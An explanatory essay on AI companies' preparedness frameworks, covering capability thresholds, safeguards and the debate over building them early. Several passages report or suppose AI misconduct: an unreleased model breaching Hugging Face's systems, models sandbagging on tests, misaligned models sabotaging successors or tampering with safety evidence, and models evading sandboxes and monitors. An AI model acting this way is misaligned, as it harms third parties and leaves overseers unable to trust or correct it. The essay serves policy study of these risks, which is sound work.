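# Preparing safeguards before AI models reach severe-risk capability thresholds

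## What preparedness frameworks are and how they arose

A preparedness framework is a policy in which an AI company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it intends to have ready by the time a model has those capabilities. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework. All three address severe harm, meaning mass casualties or economic damage on a very large scale. The rationale is that good safeguards take a long time to build, and a new model can turn out more capable than its developers expected. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one.

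### Frontier models and how developers test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were both frontier models in the autumn of 2026. To make one, a developer trains a very large network on text, code and images, then trains it further with methods that include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score. The result is a huge file of numbers, called the model's weights. Developers don't write the model's abilities in by hand, so they can't identify them from its design. Training that makes a model a better microbiology tutor may also make it a better adviser to someone who wants to grow a pathogen, and the developer has to test the finished model to find out.

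Testing starts from a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, how, and what they currently lack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a running comparison of the companies' policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists three threat models as the most common: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the development of other AI capabilities.

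The tester then looks for the missing ingredient, which in biology is usually expertise. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, are fairly representative of the methods. Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. It also tested how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions. Other tests set long written questions and compare the model's answers with those of experts.

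A low score on an evaluation may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the tester failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, and testers can easily do too little of it. In an October 2024 review that is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step before answering, or drawing many answers and keeping the best, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A newer difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and do badly on purpose. The biology chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this problem and another on testing by independent outsiders.

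Developers usually test models during training, before release and again afterwards. By April 2025 OpenAI was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company responded with a growing set of automated tests that it can run frequently, plus slower "deep dives" led by experts to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

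### Safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised action

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model. Harm can occur when a customer misuses the model, a thief copies it, or the model does something nobody authorised, and each of these calls for different engineering.

Against misuse, Anthropic described a design with four layers in its October 2024 plans:

- Access controls decide who gets which version of the model, so that a vetted biologist can ask questions that an anonymous user cannot.
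- Classifiers, which are separate AI models trained to spot dangerous content, read each request and check the answer while the main model is still producing it.
- A slower monitoring system goes over the exchanges later. A cheap model does the first scan and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- A rapid-response process deals with newly found jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's restrictions.

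Most of those safeguards run on the company's own servers, separately from the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without them and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Companies therefore need separate measures to protect the weights. Under Anthropic's 2024 plans, staff would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval to get temporary access to the weights. The company also planned to plant fake weights that would set off an alarm if an intruder touched them. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison cover the security of weights; the exception is the policy of Naver, a South Korean company.

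The third danger can arise without anyone intending harm. Developers now let models work as agents that write and run code, use tools and sometimes reach the internet, and an agent can break into systems its operators never meant it to touch. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published soon afterwards, groups the company's defences into monitoring, alignment and security. Monitoring catches bad behaviour so that staff can stop it. Alignment is training and testing meant to make such behaviour less likely. Security limits what the model can reach, mainly by running its code in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems. According to OpenAI, monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the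 work being monitored.

These dangers arise at different times. Customers can misuse a model only once they have access to it, but theft and unauthorised action are possible as soon as the weights exist, and a company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. A policy that covered only the launch would therefore miss much of the risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards in the order these dangers arise, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model, and protection against misuse added for public release.

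### The if-then rule

The core of a preparedness framework is the developer's promise to have specified, stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches a described level of ability, called a capability threshold.

In biology, for example, a capability threshold might be the ability to give substantial help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make and use a known biological weapon. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have a threshold close to this one. Very few specialists could make such a weapon today. Many more people hold a science degree, but most of them lack an expert to help when an experiment fails. A model that could fill that role would increase the number of people able to make the weapon.

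For this threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specifies a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025.

Suppose a developer trains a new model and runs an uplift trial on it. If novices who use the model do no better than novices with a search engine, the rule requires nothing new. If they do far better, the developer may release the model only with Y in place. OpenAI bases this decision on a Capabilities Report, which covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers whether the protections are good enough. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. If Y isn't ready, the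 rule implies that the developer waits, although how firmly companies commit to waiting has changed since 2023.

The rule is clear, but the evidence that a model has met its condition is often ambiguous. Early in 2025 OpenAI tested deep research, a product that searches the web and writes long reports, and judged versions without safeguards to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. A model on the cusp does not strictly meet the condition. But a company that waits for a clear positive result before starting work on safeguards will be late, so developers also try to detect when a model is approaching a threshold. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind builds its assessments on early-warning evaluations, tests meant to show that a model is nearing a threshold.

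Most developers use more than one threshold. OpenAI has two in each risk area, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards during its development as well. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to identify less extreme risks earlier.

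### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of preparedness frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September of that year. The policy's numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic defined a series of capability levels in the original policy, each with a matching ASL, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. It also promised procedures such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the policy's implementation.

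Governments took up this kind of framework almost at once. Around the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government circulated *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of nine promising safety practices for frontier developers. The first was "responsible capability scaling", which meant setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific protections at each, and being ready to pause if those protections were not in place. In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2025) later described as "a living document". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

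That same month, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish policies of this kind. Four more joined later. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies, so the other three, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, lack the if-then form. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, is mostly concerned with malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and discriminatory outputs rather than mass-casualty weapons. Nine policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven dealt with eliciting a model's full capabilities, though a threshold does little if weak testing can miss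 that a model has crossed it. Among the nine policies with thresholds, those of xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores, while most of the others describe their thresholds in words.

The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them. OpenAI now keeps a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, to meet its legal duties. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

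### The versions in force in December 2026

Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic has issued nine versions, five of them in 2026. The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. That version also introduced Risk Reports, public assessments of the overall risk from Anthropic's models, which the company now commits to publishing every three to six months. These supplement the system cards, which describe each model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026).

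OpenAI's document is older and its replacement is overdue. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 the company told reporters it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, under the existing version 2. No successor had appeared by early December. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 also remains in use, and in October Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon against both the Critical and Tracked levels.

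The companies disagree about which risks belong in a framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and handles it through other policies, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own five months later. METR listed cyber operations among the risks covered by version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, but the threshold table in version 3.4 has no row for them. OpenAI, by contrast, gave its first Critical rating in cybersecurity.

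| Developer | Document and version | Date | Risk areas covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (rewrite announced August 2026) | 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
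| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and development; misalignment |

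## The argument for building safeguards in advance

Every preparedness framework rests on an argument about timing. Developers rarely write the argument out in full, but it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Some capabilities would let people, or the models themselves, cause severe harm.
2. Models can pass from clearly below such a level to above it in less time than adequate safeguards take to build.
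3. Developers can detect the approach early enough to act on it.
4. Developers can build safeguards that lower the risk enough.
5. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer will hold back.

A developer should start building safeguards before its models reach dangerous capability levels, under a policy that specifies which safeguards each level requires.

If premises 1 and 2 are both true, a developer that waits for a model to test positive for dangerous capabilities before building safeguards will have a dangerous model without adequate protection for some time. Both premises are necessary for this conclusion. If no model could do severe harm, the safeguards would be unnecessary, and if they took only a week to build, a developer could start on the day of the positive test.

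Premises 3, 4 and 5 support the separate claim that a framework meets this need. A person can agree that preparation is urgent and still think the frameworks are useless because the tests won't detect that a model is approaching a threshold, nobody knows how to protect a model against a determined state, or companies will launch their products before the safeguards are ready.

Preparing safeguards early and withholding a model can partly substitute for each other. A developer that could be trusted to withhold a model would prevent misuse by customers even if it had prepared no safeguards, but it might then be unable to sell a finished model for years. Early work on safeguards shortens that wait, which makes the promise to withhold the model easier to keep. Withholding a model offers less protection against theft, since a thief can take a model that was never released. To prevent that, the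 developer may have to stop before training the model, which requires recognizing in advance that it is likely to reach the threshold.

### Where the argument came from

METR made this argument in September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy that states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR wanted each policy to have five parts: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. These match most of the argument's premises. Limits make sense only if some capabilities are dangerous, evaluation only if tests give early warning, and protections only if adequate ones exist. Response and accountability are meant to ensure that the developer does stop. None of the parts deals with speed, and METR offered little evidence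 that capabilities would advance faster than protections.

METR used the example of biological weapons to argue that a developer that couldn't prevent users from getting a model's help with such a weapon should not deploy the model, even internally. A developer that couldn't protect the model's weights should secure them as well as possible and develop no more models of that kind until its security improved. METR also expected premise 4 to fail for some capabilities. If a model could cause human extinction or automate AI research, adequate protection might depend on scientific advances that nobody could schedule. METR thought a policy might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

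METR credited much of the intellectual content to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who defended the idea the following month. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he estimated that a very good policy, carried out well, might cut the risk of catastrophe about tenfold. This was a personal judgment, given without a calculation. It assumed that strong signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would lead developers either to manage the risk or to pause. His main worry was whether companies would adopt good policies and implement them. He also thought a tenfold cut would leave a lot of risk, and that people could reasonably object to calling it "responsible" for private companies to impose a 1% risk of extinction.

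Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original proposal, later explained the idea at length as "if-then commitments", a term he credited to another paper. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, states premise 2 most plainly. He argues that preparing for models that don't exist yet may be necessary if dangerous abilities could appear quickly and the main protections are slow to build. Karnofsky disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

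Karnofsky's example of a dangerous capability involves a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the threshold when its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A company that expects to reach this point in a given number of years can work backwards to decide how many people to hire now. Karnofsky quoted Anthropic as saying that several of its teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time.

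Karnofsky and METR both hoped that if-then commitments would appeal to people who disagree about how near the danger is. People who expect dangerous models soon would get safeguards soon, while sceptics would agree to little more than some testing. But if safeguards take a long time to build, a developer has to pay for them before any test shows that it needs them, so sceptics would also have to accept spending on security engineers and classifiers.

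OpenAI has since applied the argument in two areas. In June 2025, it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability and was already putting protections in place. It had installed early versions on models such as o3, which was still below the threshold, and used the experience to improve its monitoring and human review. This is a practical reason to start early that doesn't depend on any forecast, because developers can find problems in a safeguard during months of use on a less dangerous model.

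Six months later OpenAI went further in cybersecurity. Scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into practice systems, had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says the company was now "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels". A developer that does this relies much less on premise 3, because it doesn't wait for a warning sign before it starts preparing safeguards. However, it may restrict some models that were never dangerous.

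Developers have also added safeguards to finished models when they were unsure whether the models had reached a capability threshold. *Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praises OpenAI for treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it was. In 2025 other major developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by the think tank BISI.

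### Stopping until developers can show safety

Some critics think that frameworks put the burden of proof in the wrong place. A framework allows a developer to continue until a test indicates danger, but these critics want the developer to stop until someone has shown that continuing is safe.

Christiano conceded much of this. He thought that an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world, and that a global, lasting and enforced pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware would reduce risk more than any company policy. METR edited its text in October 2023 after readers worried that it was presenting conditional pauses as a good substitute for that kind of pause.

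*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the frameworks' own reasoning to argue for stopping AI development. An if-then commitment written in 2020 might have required a pause once AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. The post argues that models have now done these things, or nearly done them, and that nobody knows what safeguards would be appropriate, so under such a commitment development should stop.

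A defender can answer that the imaginary commitment was badly designed, since a model can deceive a tester without being able to cause severe harm. Karnofsky expected many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two. But a developer can say the same about any threshold it is about to cross. The post identifies a weakness in any rule that its author can rewrite, but it doesn't prove that development should stop today. As I read it, a pause follows only if the old threshold was a good one.

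Christiano objected to stopping on practical grounds. If Western developers paused their large training runs while chip production continued, the stock of chips would grow, and development could later catch up fast or move to countries with laxer rules. A commenter under his post disputed this, saying the research group AI Impacts had found no historical analogue for such a catch-up. Neither side has much evidence. Both agree that if premises 3 and 4 fail, because tests can't give warning or no adequate safeguard exists, the frameworks also imply a pause.

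### Waiting for evidence of harm

The serious case for waiting is that predictions of harm from new technology are often wrong and restrictions based on them also harm people, though hardly anyone proposes waiting for a mass-casualty attack. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that the American government once restricted encryption software for fear that it would help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution, but they want a stronger justification for limiting activity that has not yet hurt anyone.

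With an engineered pandemic, the first incident could be the catastrophe, and safeguards started afterwards would take months to build. For these reasons, OpenAI in June 2025 rejected waiting for a biological attack before building safeguards. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, likewise urges governments to build layered defences before AI-enabled bioweapons are "demonstrably effective". Waiting makes sense when harms are small, frequent and reversible. Karnofsky accepted that some AI risks build up through many minor incidents, and that people may handle these best by noticing and reacting.

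Developers have more room to learn from incidents in cybersecurity. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities and was strengthening its safety requirements. OpenAI learned something from the breach that it had not learned from its tests, and the harm was far from severe. There is no guarantee that the next incident will do as little harm.

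### Defending society rather than the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also propose placing the main defences against misuse outside the model, because a model usually lacks information about how its output will be used. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker uses a fake message to steal a password. The attacker asks one model to summarise a person's public profile and another to write a friendly email. Each request is harmless on its own, and only the attacker's software connects them. A model strict enough to refuse these requests would be useless to honest marketers, but an email filter can catch the message whoever wrote it.

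They would treat biology the same way, with checks on people who order synthetic DNA and controls on dangerous materials and equipment. These measures work whether a terrorist uses AI or a textbook, but restrictions on models fail everywhere at once if someone steals the weights or trains an equivalent. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so withholding a model delays access to similar capabilities only briefly.

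This approach competes with frameworks, but it doesn't justify waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act before harm occurs, and premise 2 may apply even more strongly to public defences. A company can order its staff to build a classifier, whereas better DNA screening needs laws, budgets and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done poorly at this. If public defences take years to build, holding back a model for a few months is worthwhile, and they accept that testing before release could give defenders useful time.

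The disagreement in biology is about priorities, since OpenAI also asks for DNA screening and earlier detection of new pathogens. Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-accelerated bioengineering, thinks stronger safeguards on frontier models will do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) points out that chatbots are not the key tools for biological design. BISI reports that only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI tools have any safeguards, and most preparedness frameworks don't cover such tools.

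However, the boundary between general-purpose AI and specialised biological tools is weakening. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, general-purpose agents can increasingly run biological design workflows by themselves, which opens some of the specialised tools to people who couldn't operate them before. A safeguard on the agent could therefore block one route to a tool without its own safeguards, though an expert could still use the tool directly.

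### Whether severe harm is plausible

The case for premise 1 usually starts from biology. Karnofsky argued that someone with the right experience could make certain chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget, without materials that are especially hard to get. The main obstacle would then be a lack of expertise, which a capable enough model could remove.

There is evidence for parts of this story, though none of it shows that a model has enabled an attack. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Kaelber reports that researchers have grown AI-designed viruses in the laboratory. For the related task of designing proteins that bind to a target, he estimates that about one in a thousand designs worked in 2022 and about half in 2025, which brings such projects within reach of small teams.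 He also cites Anthropic's disclosure of five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks such evidence measures the wrong thing. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she observes that since the 1980s analysts have predicted that each new technology would make bioweapons easier to develop. In her account, weapons programmes have been held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully put into words.

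Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Its designers, at an institute in Russia, sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory still needed five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and they then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions. If trained staff with full instructions struggled this much, a novice with a chatbot should do worse. The novice couldn't tell good advice from bad, and would still have to produce, stabilise and disseminate the agent, each of which requires different skills.

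Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, replied to this kind of argument that October in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They say that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs months to years to learn to adapt a protocol to local conditions, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They contend that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, and they point to the thousands of students, many still in high school, who enter an annual competition in engineering biological systems.

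The Soviet case is strong evidence about industrial production of a military weapon, but weaker evidence about a small group that wants to release a self-spreading pathogen, since that group would not need a factory. But if basic laboratory skills are as common as SecureBio argues in its reply, a lack of them can't be what has prevented attacks, and a model adds much only if it can supply the expert judgment that Jia and colleagues agree is a real barrier. Models' high scores on troubleshooting questions suggest that they might. In a trial with 153 novices, though, access to chatbots did not significantly improve performance on laboratory tasks. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a forum post about the result, argues that help to experts matters more and will come first.

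Kaelber takes a position between the two camps. He thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but that the tools can't invent a virus from scratch and people still need laboratory supplies. Karnofsky also allowed that tight enough control of materials could make these weapons infeasible even with expert advice. The danger of a given capability therefore depends partly on the public defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want to build.

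Cyber capabilities also support Premise 1, so it doesn't rest on biology alone. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, meaning among other things that the model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. Models' ability to help cause harm is better documented in cybersecurity than in biology, and a cyberattack requires no laboratory work. The scale of the damage remains uncertain because defenders can use the same models to find and repair the flaws first.

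Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection does not refute premise 1, which is only that some level of capability would be enough. It does suggest that the level in biology is higher than a written test can reveal. A model that answers virologists' questions provides the equivalent of the protocols that reached Stepnogorsk, but the factory also needed the visiting scientists.

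## How developers define severe-risk thresholds

To act on premise 1, a developer must write down what level of capability it considers dangerous. In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic defined a capability threshold as a level of ability, chosen in advance, at which existing safeguards would leave meaningfully more risk and the developer would need stronger ones. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now have seventeen such thresholds between them. Many cover similar dangers, but a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's.

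### Limits on capability, risk and computing power

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of harm that a developer or a government will tolerate. A hypothetical threshold might allow a model to add at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. This probability is closer to what people care about than a model's abilities are, but nobody can measure it in a laboratory, because it depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, what equipment they have and whether the police catch them. Testers can measure whether novices do better at a task with a model's help, so developers use capability thresholds as a substitute.

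A capability threshold doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to release a model that has crossed a threshold if the remaining risk is "acceptable". Google gives no figure for acceptable risk and concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

Developers are more exact about the size of the harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Neither definition is a risk threshold, because neither specifies how likely the harm can be before the risk is unacceptable.

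A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. Some laws use compute thresholds to decide which models they cover. These thresholds are convenient because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use, but computation is an increasingly poor guide to a model's abilities. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training. Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation, required a full round of tests but no new safeguards.

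A safeguard level describes the protections around a model. Anthropic's ASLs referred to both models and protections until the company restricted the term to protections in October 2024. A model under ASL-3 has not necessarily crossed a capability threshold. Under version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 if it could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold.

### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

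OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, which it developed partly from a framework published by Meta:

1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** The harm could reach the scale in OpenAI's definition.
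4. **Net new:** Tools that existed before frontier AI, for instance in 2021, could not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People suffer the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it after it has begun.

A risk can be severe and plausible and still fail the second criterion, which concerns the state of testing. OpenAI puts such risks in "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical levels. The five categories are nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and undermining safeguards. OpenAI treats the last two partly as threats to the rest of the framework, since a model that sandbags could hide a High capability in biology. If testers can't overcome sandbagging, OpenAI may have to assume a conservative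 upper bound on what the model can do.

### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have two thresholds in this area. Google's cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. The definitions below come from the OpenAI and Google frameworks and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

| Developer | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
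| OpenAI | High | Help people with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat, to a meaningful degree beyond what the tools of 2021 allowed |
| OpenAI | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to equipment, make a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm |
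| Google DeepMind | Critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a weapon with serious catastrophic potential, and to deploy it |
| Anthropic | Novel weapons | Replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to design and deploy a new weapon |

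OpenAI's High threshold covers only creating a threat, while Anthropic's very similar threshold for non-novel weapons also covers deploying it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that producing, stabilising and disseminating an agent each require different skills. If she is right, a model could reach OpenAI's threshold well before it reached Anthropic's.

Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools of 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work, but no specialised expertise. It chose 2023 to see how much risk the current generations of models were creating. If a developer instead compared each new model with the previous one, each increase in risk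 might look small, and models could become very dangerous without any crossing a threshold.

Google defines its thresholds by outcome. A model crosses the Critical threshold when its help would raise the expected harm in a set of reference scenarios to a severe scale. This comes close to a risk threshold and requires estimating how likely attacks are and how bad they would be. The Tracked and Critical levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, welcomes the earlier Tracked level but objects that Google never explains the difference. Google also has alert thresholds, which indicate that a model may soon reach a Critical level, whereas a Tracked level marks a smaller danger that needs its own safeguards.

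Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has changed the most. Version 2.1 concerned state programmes with moderate resources, and the test was whether a model could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the standard of a world-class state programme. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026, and the test is now whether a model could take the place of one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The weapon must be capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Under the new wording, a model could help such a team a great deal without crossing the threshold, as long as the team still needed the specialist.

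### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity covers a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

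The High threshold for cybersecurity also protects OpenAI from its own models. If a model can act for long periods without direction and get past sandboxes and monitoring, the company may lose its ability to track every other risk. High capability in cybersecurity, unlike High capability in biology, therefore requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale.

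Google has only one threshold for cyberattacks, its Critical level. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks.

### Models that act against their developers

Anthropic and Google also have thresholds for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's third threshold, "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", applies to models that have a moderate ability to act on their own and to deceive, and that people rely on heavily and give extensive access to sensitive assets. Such a model crosses the threshold if it could plausibly commit sabotage that made a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic thinks this applies first inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of its successors or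 tamper with evidence about their safety.

The same model could therefore be above the threshold at a company that lets it write training code and below it at one that only uses it to answer customers' questions. A developer can stay below this threshold by giving the model less access, which isn't possible with a threshold for biological knowledge.

Google has a Tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness", which are abilities a model would need to evade control. A model reaches this level when it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The GovAI reviewer calls this wording "notably vague" and considers this level arguably the most important Tracked level to get right.

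OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no comparable category, but its Frontier Governance Framework describes three tiers of "loss of control." At the second tier, a model does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement.

### Automated AI research

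Automated AI research is the hardest of these risks to define because the immediate danger is faster AI progress. A model that improves other models may not hurt anyone directly, but it could shorten the time between dangerous capabilities, leaving less time to build safeguards. The three companies define the threshold by whether a model can replace researchers, how fast progress becomes, or both.

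| Developer | Threshold | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No test |
| OpenAI | Critical | Works as a superhuman research scientist; this alone is enough | Or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
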